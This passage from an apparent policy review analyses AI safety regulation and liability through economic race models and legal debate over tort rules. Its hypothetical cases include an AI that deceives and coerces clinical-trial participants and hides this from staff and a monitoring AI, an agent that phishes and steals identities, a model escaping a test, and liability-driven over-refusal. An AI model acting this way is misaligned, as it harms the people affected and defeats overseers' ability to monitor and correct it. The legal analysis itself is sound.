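| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the developer, 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49 lowers the safety of a product that was already at 0.50, because the developer can save money by leaving the safety work to the specialist. Without the rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so all the developer's safety work reaches the customer and brings in revenue. With the rule, the developer can add nothing and the specialist must still bring the product up to 0.49. The developer then collects half the revenue at no cost, and the specialist barely breaks even. Any minimum between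 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and the lowest of them cut safety by about a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues also let the companies adjust the revenue split in response to the rule. In their worked example with a minimum of 0.49, the developer gets 88% of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and the product is still at 0.49. They prove that some weak minimum on the specialist backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

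The last row shows the other main result. Each company profits from the other's safety work, but neither can rely on the other to do it. A minimum safety requirement for both companies removes that doubt, doubles the product's safety and increases both companies' profits, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Europe has avoided the order that backfires in this model, because its duties on general-purpose models took effect before those on high-risk uses.

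### A supply chain in which minimums do not backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different result in a model with one developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. An agency loses money when the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency then adds its own training before they compete for travellers.

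Suppose accidents are costly enough that each agency wants 100 units of safety training in its chatbot. The developer supplies 40 and the agency adds 60. Requiring agencies to ensure a total of at least 80 changes nothing, while requiring 120 makes each agency add 80. If the regulator instead requires the developer to supply 70, each agency cuts its own training to 30 and the total stays at 100. A minimum on either side therefore never lowers the total, but a moderate one on the developer may only change who supplies the training.

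Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the payment alone appears to be enough to explain it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the split before the developer starts work, so a developer that skimps keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the developer does its safety work before it negotiates. If it skimps, the agencies have to spend more on training, so they pay a lower fee. A stricter minimum on the agencies makes the developer's safety work more valuable to them.

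Real contracts have features of both games. They are closer to the backfiring game when a customer signs a long contract and then receives whatever model comes next, and closer to Tsoy's when the customer tests each new model before choosing a supplier.

Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and everyone's safety training and profits stay the same. On this view, it matters little for safety that developers' terms often make the business customer responsible for mistakes. But the argument assumes that the developer and the agency can write the agency's safety training into their contract, and that both can pay any damages they owe.

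Adding to the liability the agencies already bear has two effects. It rewards safety training, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces how much is worth spending on safety. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most of the accidents.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and it assumes perfect enforcement. Even then, a very strict minimum can drive the developer out of the market or lead the agencies to do without AI.

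### Racing to be first

In both of these models, the developer faces no rival trying to release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a simple model of a race between developers. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level s, and otherwise ends in disaster. A number e, from 0 to 1, measures how much each team minds a rival's success. At 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

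Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s·e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(e·n)

With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same values, it is 80%. If there are two teams and e is halved, meaning they mind losing half as much, both take every precaution.

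In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. This complicates the case for disclosure laws, because rivals can learn where they stand from a published assessment of a model's abilities.

A laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) showed a similar tendency, with participants who were behind choosing unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeated the game with AI models as players, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices raise the chance that the company loses everything at the end. Raising the maximum chance of that loss from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe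 development.

### Whether liability slows a race

It seems natural that a big enough danger would make rivals careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not if the disaster would hurt all of them equally. Two players can each release a very powerful AI. Releasing costs I, and the system works safely with probability π. If it works, the player that released it wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both lose D. A player compares

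releasing first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival release: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is in both lines, so it cancels out. The player releases as soon as V is above I/π, however large D is.

Suppose releasing costs $10 billion, the chance of success is 80%, and a disaster would cost each player $100 billion. Each player will release once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion, although a release has a positive expected profit only if the prize exceeds $37.5 billion, and the two players together gain only if it exceeds $62.5 billion.

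Liability changes the comparison because it falls only on the player that releases. If that player must also pay $50 billion when the system fails, the trigger rises to $25 billion. A payment of $200 billion, twice the loss each player suffers, raises it to $62.5 billion. Tan finds that sharing the prize can also raise the trigger. With these figures, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would raise it to the same $62.5 billion.

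Tan would have the developer deposit money before release and forfeit it for releasing without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This avoids relying on a lawsuit after a disaster, when there may be no courts left. The deposit is closer to a pre-release rule than to tort liability, and its value depends on how reliable the certificate is. Under the formula, the developer pays only if the system fails, and a payment due one time in five would deter less than a deposit lost for certain. But Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a developer expecting to dominate the world might choose to forfeit the money.

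The cancellation depends on the pessimistic assumption that the rival will release anyway and run the same risk. A developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it estimates its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the trigger in the example falls to zero.

A developer has a reason to wait if its restraint would reduce the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily. Under some conditions, the leader races a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until that research or the other firm catches up. Neither firm gains by abandoning this pattern, so they keep to it without a regulator.

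### Whether mandatory safety work slows a race

Required testing can make each model safer while giving its developer a reason to move faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. The labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Moving slowly gives safety research more time, but each lab also wants to get there first and win most of the market.

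The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The table gives Gan's results for other cases. Two of the durations, 16 and 37 months, were calculated from Gan's formula.

| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race, each spending 5% on safety | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
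| The same race, but each lab must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Each lab counts all the risk its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| One limit on capability research for all labs, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One limit for all labs, set to maximise their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The required safety spending reduces the risk, but the labs also shift computing power from serving customers to building capabilities. Gan finds a similar response when safety research becomes 25% more productive. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to do little to slow the labs.

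The third row is close to what an ideal liability rule would do, although Gan does not model liability. In an ordinary race, each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, because its rivals bear the rest. Making each lab count the whole danger cuts the risk by more than half, and competition for customers accounts for most of the remaining gap between that result and the best common limit. The comparison is imperfect because Gan counts only the labs' own losses. A court that also charged labs for harm to the public would slow them further, but it would have to collect the money before any catastrophe that would destroy all the labs.

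The chance of catastrophe also depends on the number of labs, falling to 53% with two labs instead of three and rising to 81% with four. A rule expensive enough to drive out one competitor could therefore lower the risk in this model, but it would also make the industry more concentrated.

### Rivals outside the law's reach

The most common objection to binding American developers is that Chinese ones would overtake them. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, and Tan's remedy assumes a regulator that can make either player pay. The closest case is the one in which one of Gan's three labs restrains itself and the other two remain free. The industry then gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. How the free labs react depends on the size of the market leader's prize relative to the value of a losing lab. In Gan's main case, they ignore a small restraint by their rival and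 slow down somewhat in response to a large one. If foreign labs reacted the same way, a domestic law would do some good, but less than a treaty.

The restrained lab loses market position. In Gan's model, three labs that arrive together each have a 33% chance of winning the prize. If only one of them waits three months, its chance falls to about 29%, and if it waits a year, to about 17%. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed would thus lower a lab's chance of winning but would not put it out of the race. These odds depend on Gan's assumption about how much an early arrival is worth.

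Suppose, in Tan's example, that a $50 billion liability applies to only one of the two players. That player will not release until the prize reaches $25 billion, while its rival is willing to release at $12.5 billion. The rival no longer has to fear losing the race before the prize reaches $25 billion, but the law cannot make it wait.

Whether a rule reaches foreign rivals depends on what triggers it. The EU's duties apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so they do not favour foreign sellers there. US rules on training and internal deployment can miss foreign rivals, because US regulators cannot inspect a laboratory in Shenzhen. Tort law reaches foreign developers only partly, because an American can sue one over harm suffered at home but may struggle to collect if it has no assets in the country. The objection that rules favour foreign rivals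 is therefore strongest against rules on internal deployment, which may also matter most if the danger starts before release.

### What the numbers rest on

These models can provide counterexamples to general claims. Laufer and colleagues' example shows that a safety minimum is not always better than none, and Tan's shows that a larger shared danger need not make competitors more careful. The models cannot show how often such things happen, because almost none of their figures are measurements. Laufer and colleagues set every cost and revenue figure in their example to 1. Gan chose the value of arriving early so that the labs would use half their computing power on capabilities, then found that the contest accounts for most of the pressure to race, a share that Gan acknowledges depends largely on this choice. If the race lasts less than about 13 months, no value of arriving early makes the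 labs use half their computing power this way.

Some of the missing facts can be measured. Developers' contracts would show whether a safer model earns a higher fee, and so whether the backfiring game or Tsoy's is closer to the truth. Engineers could test how much of a model's unsafe behaviour a specialist can repair. Labs' records of how they divide computing power would show whether they speed up when they must do more safety work. Sales figures from around a delayed release would help to show how much a month's lead is worth, and the argument about rivals depends most on that number.

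## Legal arguments about which rule would work

The models so far assume that liability makes a developer pay when its system does harm. Lawyers disagree about when an American court would make a developer pay and what proof it would require. Nearly all accept that developers should pay for some harm, but they dispute whether to rely mainly on courts or regulators, and whether a developer that took every reasonable precaution should still have to pay.

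### Courts or regulators

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law can help fill the gap until the United States has meaningful regulation, and should supplement that regulation afterwards. Courts judge conduct after the harm, so nobody has to rewrite the rules each time the technology changes, and companies find it harder to lobby the courts of fifty states than one agency. But if they had to choose, they would choose regulation. Someone whose bank password is stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved. Judges sometimes refuse to impose "enormous" liability on one company, and courts can't easily price the injury from election interference. Van der Merwe and her colleagues also fear a winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to release may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and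 so the least worried by the threat of a lawsuit.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way to govern AI, with regulation filling the gaps. He says liability makes developers pay directly for the risks they impose on others. It also lets a jury assess the danger after a particular failure, with expert testimony from both sides, while a regulator must estimate in advance how dangerous a model is and which precautions are worth their cost. Weil also thinks regulators are good at enforcing known safety practices but bad at making companies look for new ones, which a company has reason to do if it expects to pay for every harm.

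He accepts that courts may move too slowly, so he wants legislatures to write the liability rules in advance. He would restrain overconfident developers by requiring them to buy insurance, since insurers would judge the risk more cautiously.

Weil's comparison is most convincing against a regulator that tells companies how to build a safe model, because nobody yet knows how to do that for very capable systems. It is less convincing against a regulator that makes companies test their models and lets outsiders check the work, because an official can require testing without knowing the results in advance.

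Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, objects specifically to state liability rules. In 2025, he supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation because he expected differing state rules to stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because norms about AI are still forming, and he doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply it consistently. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replies that unsettled norms are a reason to prefer liability. He argues that legislators cannot agree on a sensible safety rule while experts disagree about the size of the danger, but a court needs only an injured person and the facts of the injury. He adds that strict liability has no compliance requirements that could differ between states.

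That last point holds only if all the states adopt strict liability. If one state adopted it and its neighbour kept negligence, developers would face the variation that worries Frazier. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect such variation, since states already differ over whether gun makers can be liable for mass shootings. A developer that sells one model nationwide might build it for the strictest state. That would save paperwork but let one legislature set policy for the country. Weil accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules.

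### Whether a careful developer should pay

Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because a general-purpose model helps and harms people through the same abilities. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, or a medical chatbot might suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis that leads to a patient's death. Under general strict liability, the developer would pay in both cases, however many other patients the model had helped. To avoid this liability, developers might train their models to refuse doubtful requests, as described earlier. They might also sell to businesses instead of the public, because a chatbot could make people in mental distress worse. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if its decision to offer the advice was unreasonable.

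Weil answers that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. If developers can make models much safer without making them much less useful, the threat of paying damages will push them to do it. Like Shavell, he would use subsidies to reward developers for benefits to third parties.

The dispute therefore depends on how much useful help developers would withhold, which neither writer measures. One hint that the effect is real is that Anthropic, in its published principles for its models, warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". The company wrote that under a legal system in which negligence is the default. Strict liability would presumably add to the fear, but the quotation does not show by how much.

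A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. American courts generally apply strict liability for activities such as blasting to the people who carry them out, not to those who sold them the equipment. The current restatement of tort law, a summary that guides judges, also excludes activities in common use from this kind of liability. As more companies build models that can hack, it will become harder to call those models abnormal.

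A legislature could override these limits, but it would have to decide which abilities count. A model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own seems an easy case. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that finds flaws in complicated software should count too, or one that finds them only in simple software. The sensible way to decide is to compare the harm each is likely to do with the reasons for releasing it, which is already a negligence analysis. He adds that once attackers have such models, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers.

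Weil argues against a negligence rule because courts examine only some of a defendant's choices. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

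Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless. He adds that under California's standard jury instruction, jurors simply consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. In the suits he found, AI developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. This is weak evidence about how courts would rule, because a developer's lawyers have good reason to avoid admitting that the company released something it did not understand.

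### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Neither rule can make a developer pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of such a disaster in advance, when a smaller accident reveals the danger.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is

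0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

and the court awards each participant another $20 million in punitive damages to cover it.

The punitive award is 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples, although some precedents support them. Courts also require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could seldom prove in a case like this. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. Courts' reluctance to allow high multiples would be harder to overcome, because it is based on the constitutional right to due process.

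The award would also be too small unless an accident was certain to reveal the danger. If only one such system in ten fails in a way that leads to a lawsuit, the multiplier described earlier raises the necessary award to $20 billion. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if warning accidents are unlikely. It also works badly if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer might train its models not to deceive trial participants without making them less likely to deceive people when more is at stake.

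The jury would also have to estimate a figure like 0.2%. Weil answers that every safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate with new information from a failure. But much of the evidence would probably come from the developer's own tests, and a developer that expected a $2 billion award might prefer not to run them.

### What an injured person must prove

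Ramakrishnan concedes that proving negligence is too great a burden for some victims. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself. If his parents sue, they could probably find evidence of carelessness in the company's files, but the cost of the search reduces what they can expect from a settlement and may deter them from suing. Expert witnesses are also scarce. Many independent testers used to work for the developers and depend on their goodwill for access to models.

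He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". The parents would have to prove that the model's behaviour was clearly flawed and caused the death. That would be enough to take the case to a jury, which could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. The company could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful. In a more aggressive version, the company would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

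The idea extends an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several tests:

- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
- It violated a clear safety expectation that society holds.
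- It contradicted the developer's own specific intentions for its behaviour.

A test based only on a developer's actual intentions could punish the developer for writing precise rules for its model. The proposal therefore also counts intentions that a careful developer would have had.

A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, SB 358, goes further. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it did. Under current Rhode Island law, as Weil describes it, the victims must prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under SB 358, they would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The developer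 would then be liable, however careful it had been. Some torts depend on what a person knew or intended, so the bill lets a court presume that an AI system had the state of mind the court would infer from similar conduct by a person, though the developer can try to rebut this.

The malfunction doctrine and SB 358 would often lead to the same result, because a developer whose agent stole identities would struggle to persuade a jury that it had been careful. They differ when the developer was careful, because the malfunction doctrine still gives it a chance of winning.

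The phishing victims face a further problem under ordinary negligence law, which protects people mainly against injury and property damage, and only in narrow circumstances against financial loss or distress. A consumer defrauded by a negligently built AI sales agent may therefore have no claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be fraud if a person did it.

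Causation is another obstacle, because if a developer skipped a test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury. Weil argues that this is too hard because AI models are opaque, and that strict liability would avoid the problem. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. No one could prove that a search would have saved him, but an appeals court ordered full damages. A later federal ruling held that if conduct is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

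Judges who relax the requirement when the defendant was careless might be less willing to do so under strict liability, where the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan calls this speculative. Relaxing the requirement would not help the person with the stolen bank password, who does not know there is anyone to sue.

### Conduct that falls between the rules

Products liability covers only sales and other commercial distribution, even in states whose courts treat a model as a product. The table gives Ramakrishnan's view of which rules apply to harm that doesn't arise from commercial distribution. Where the rule is negligence, the victim must prove that the defendant was negligent.

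| How the harm happens | Products liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| An insider steals badly guarded model weights and uses them to kill people | Does not apply | Applies |
| A developer gives a model to an outside tester without proper checks, and someone there misuses it | Does not apply | Applies |
| A developer publishes weights for commercial advantage after poor testing, and the model induces a teenager to harm himself | Arguably applies | Applies, unless a court makes a policy exception |
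| The same, but without a commercial motive | Almost certainly does not apply | Applies, unless a court makes a policy exception |
| A company uses an unreleased model as its online sales agent, and the model feeds a man's delusions until he attacks his brother | Does not apply | Applies |

A developer that feared only products claims could therefore reduce its exposure by keeping a dangerous model in-house, where it might still do harm. Courts could extend products liability to cover these cases, but then a hobbyist who put a free model into an app might also have to pay, because everyone who distributes a defective product can be liable for it.

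Whether the law treats a model as a product may also affect where a developer spends its safety budget. In a typical California design case, the jury weighs the product's benefits against its risks and considers whether a safer design was feasible. That test suits a complaint about a model's written instructions, which a developer can redesign, better than one about inadequate testing, because training produces most of a model's behaviour without anyone designing it. A negligence instruction focuses the jury more directly on the company's conduct. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favours products liability for AI, replies that plaintiffs can also cite choices about training data and testing in a products claim. Ramakrishnan agrees but worries that a jury told to look for an alternative design will give those choices the wrong weight.

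When a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model. Nobody keeps such logs for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that the causation requirement thus gives developers a reason to choose open release, the riskier option. Under negligence, a court can count that choice against the developer. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, fears that liability would instead discourage open release. A developer can always protect a closed model better than an open one, so he thinks any liability rule would in effect be strict liability for open models. Both could be right, because victims would find it harder to sue an open-weight developer, but a court that did reach the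 evidence would find it easier to blame that developer.

Tort suits cannot address some effects of open release. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI rushes out an unsafe product in response. Weil accepts that nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for the harm, and thinks this may justify direct regulation of open releases.

A developer may also escape liability when someone else uses its model to commit a crime, because courts tend not to hold defendants responsible for third-party misuse they could not have foreseen. Developers have publicly warned about misuse of their models, so van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would let such lawsuits proceed. But judges can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and some have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable crimes.

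Ball would rule out most of these suits. He argues that fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and that AI will be as basic to the economy as telephones or electricity. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should pay for everything that humans then do. He would still hold a developer responsible if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

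The telephone comparison is weak because a telephone company does not decide what callers may say, while a developer trains its model to refuse some requests and can monitor its use. Ball lists resistance to manipulation and monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison supports protecting developers in exchange for regulation, as Ball proposes, better than it supports protecting them outright.

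### The disincentive to investigate

A developer that looks for dangers in its model may find some, and its record of them may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm. The record also shows that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. The company can cite the same record as evidence of care, but it cannot know in advance which side the record will help more. Makers of toxic substances have long faced the same choice about whether to look for dangers in their products.

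Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI for two reasons. Regulators require manufacturers of many other dangerous products to test them and report the risks, while American AI developers face much weaker duties. Most of the leading experts on frontier models also work for the companies that build them, so few others can look for risks if those companies don't.

Strict liability might help because a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less use for the company's files. Van der Merwe and two colleagues suggested it for certain kinds of risk, but Ramakrishnan, one of the three, had become more doubtful by 2026. Signs of recklessness would still increase punitive damages. Evidence that a model can do harm would also become more costly to the developer, since a victim could win by proving causation without proving carelessness.

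Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that negligence suits make information public. To prove carelessness, a plaintiff has to investigate the company's safety procedures, its internal arguments and the risks it chose to accept. The findings can damage the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan, who reports their theory, cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls, and studies finding that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they have to pay. He does not think this justifies making the parents of a dead teenager search a company's files before they can recover damages. Punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, so the parents' lawyers would still have a reason to search.

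The theory is also limited because a lawsuit can expose an employee's written warning but not the results of a test that nobody ran. The threat of exposure should therefore do the most good in companies that have another reason to investigate, such as a regulator's order. In companies without such a reason, the threat may further discourage investigation.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that companies benefit from keeping good records. They cite research on nuclear security, based on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. They also point out that a company cannot safely defend itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In 1932, an American court held that a tugboat without a working radio fell short of reasonable care, although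 most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The nuclear research may not apply to AI, however. Inspectors and insurers already monitor nuclear operators, so missing records would look suspicious, but there may be no sign that an AI developer never ran a test.

### Gambling when near insolvency

Liability can also make a company in trouble more reckless, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion, with no debts, could rush out a model that has a 20% chance of earning $20 billion and an 80% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. (These figures are invented.) Success would leave the developer worth $30 billion and failure would leave it with nothing. Its expected worth would fall to $6 billion, so it has no reason to take the gamble.

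Now suppose it has already caused another disaster and is certain to owe $15 billion when the case ends. If it doesn't release the model, its owners will be left with nothing. If it releases the model and succeeds, it can pay the $15 billion and keep another $15 billion. If the release fails, the owners lose nothing more. The gamble is therefore worth $3 billion to them, though it still has an expected loss of $4 billion for society.

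The danger lasts from the day the company learns of the first disaster until the court enforces its judgment, which may take years. Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation is somewhat weaker under negligence than under strict liability, because the developer has a better chance of escaping the first claim and further reckless conduct could turn the jury against it. A government bailout would not remove the temptation entirely, because directors and officers could still expect to lose much more if the company failed.

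He suggests that legislatures consider several changes to counter the two effects:

- A developer that loses a suit would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not employed competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
- After certain catastrophes, its directors and officers would be personally liable if the company had not employed such outsiders.
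- The company would face penalties, and its directors and officers might have to pay personally, if it had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

Personal liability matters because extra damages cannot deter a company that ordinary damages would already bankrupt. A director's money would not cover the harm from a catastrophe, but the fear of losing it might discourage the director from taking the risk. The rule about rivals' precautions would spread good practices without a regulator having to choose them, but it would have no effect on a precaution that every developer skipped. All four proposals also depend on someone tracing the harm to the developer and winning a suit, which is less likely if the developer never looked for the danger.

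Ramakrishnan, the main defender of negligence for AI, doubts that such changes would be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, he wrote that strict government rules might be premature and that tort law should lead. By 2026, he thought that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that tort law could not be the principal safeguard. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent bodies the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

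### Contracts and certificates in place of lawsuits

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball prefers contracts to tort suits. He imagines AI systems negotiating the terms for each customer. A developer might offer a florist generous cover if an AI agent fails, and a hospital much less. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models. In return, developers would be protected from tort claims. Customers would know in advance what they could recover, unlike in a lawsuit.

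A reader commenting on the essay points out that the debate over liability is mainly about people who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that contracts could provide for harm to bystanders, but the bystanders would not take part in the bargaining, and neither the florist nor the developer has much reason to pay for generous terms on their behalf. He also says the system probably would not cover catastrophic risks.

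His more developed proposal is private certification. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose one, submit to an audit about once a year, and receive a safe harbour from all tort liability for other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it broke the standards, and the protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. Competition between the private bodies is meant to keep costs down and encourage better ways of checking models.

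Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end protection for every developer it had certified. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the commission might hesitate to use a penalty that also harms careful companies, and Ball accepts that the penalty is blunt and meant only for serious misconduct.

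Any safe harbour weakens the incentive to exceed the standard, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it could freeze safety practices while the science is young. Ball's system is also weak because developers would join only if they feared lawsuits over misuse. If courts rejected those suits, as he thinks they should, a certificate would be worth little.

It would also need a clear line between a user's misuse and a model's own misconduct, since the safe harbour covers only misuse. The line is harder to draw with agents. The user in Weil's example asked only for a profitable business, so the phishing would seem to fall outside the safe harbour. If the user had told the agent to make money by any means, the developer and the victims would dispute whether the phishing was misuse or a malfunction, and a court would have to decide.

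## What happened in other industries when the rules changed

Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan measured whether liability would make AI models safer or merely less useful. But economists have measured how firms in several older industries responded when a court or legislature abruptly changed the rules.

Most of these studies compare firms that a new rule affected with similar firms that it did not, and measure how much each group changed. If the affected firms changed more, the researchers attribute the difference to the rule. The method fails if something else happened to only one group at about the same time.

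### Liability and research spending

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993), an early and much-cited study, compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs in the 1980s, rather than companies before and after a rule change. At average levels, liability costs raised research intensity (research spending relative to the size of the business) by 15%. At very high levels of expected liability, the effect turned negative. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies were redesigning goods to avoid lawsuits. But a company that makes new and hazardous products will tend to spend a lot on both research and insurance, so the two could rise together even if lawsuits had no effect on companies' plans.

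In 2017 the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared states that had limited malpractice suits against doctors with states that had not. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that patenting of medical devices fell significantly in the states with limits. Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors who worry about lawsuits buy equipment that prevents injuries, so manufacturers invent more of it. A hospital that patients can sue over an AI system's mistakes might likewise pay more for a reliable model.

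In both studies, manufacturers changed how much they invested in new products. Frontier developers also have money for research, and they release new products much faster, so a change in their research plans should show up sooner. The possible claims are less comparable in size. A developer that might have to pay for a cyberattack on thousands of companies faces liability closer to the very high levels at which Viscusi and Moore found that research fell.

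### Suppliers that stopped selling

The best-documented case of liability driving useful products off the market began with an artificial jaw joint. Vitek made the leading implant of this kind in the 1980s. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1983, and surgeons liked it until the implants began to break up and patients lost bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

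DuPont decided to stop selling materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which made silicone, stopped in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded proof that the buyer could cover the supplier's legal costs.

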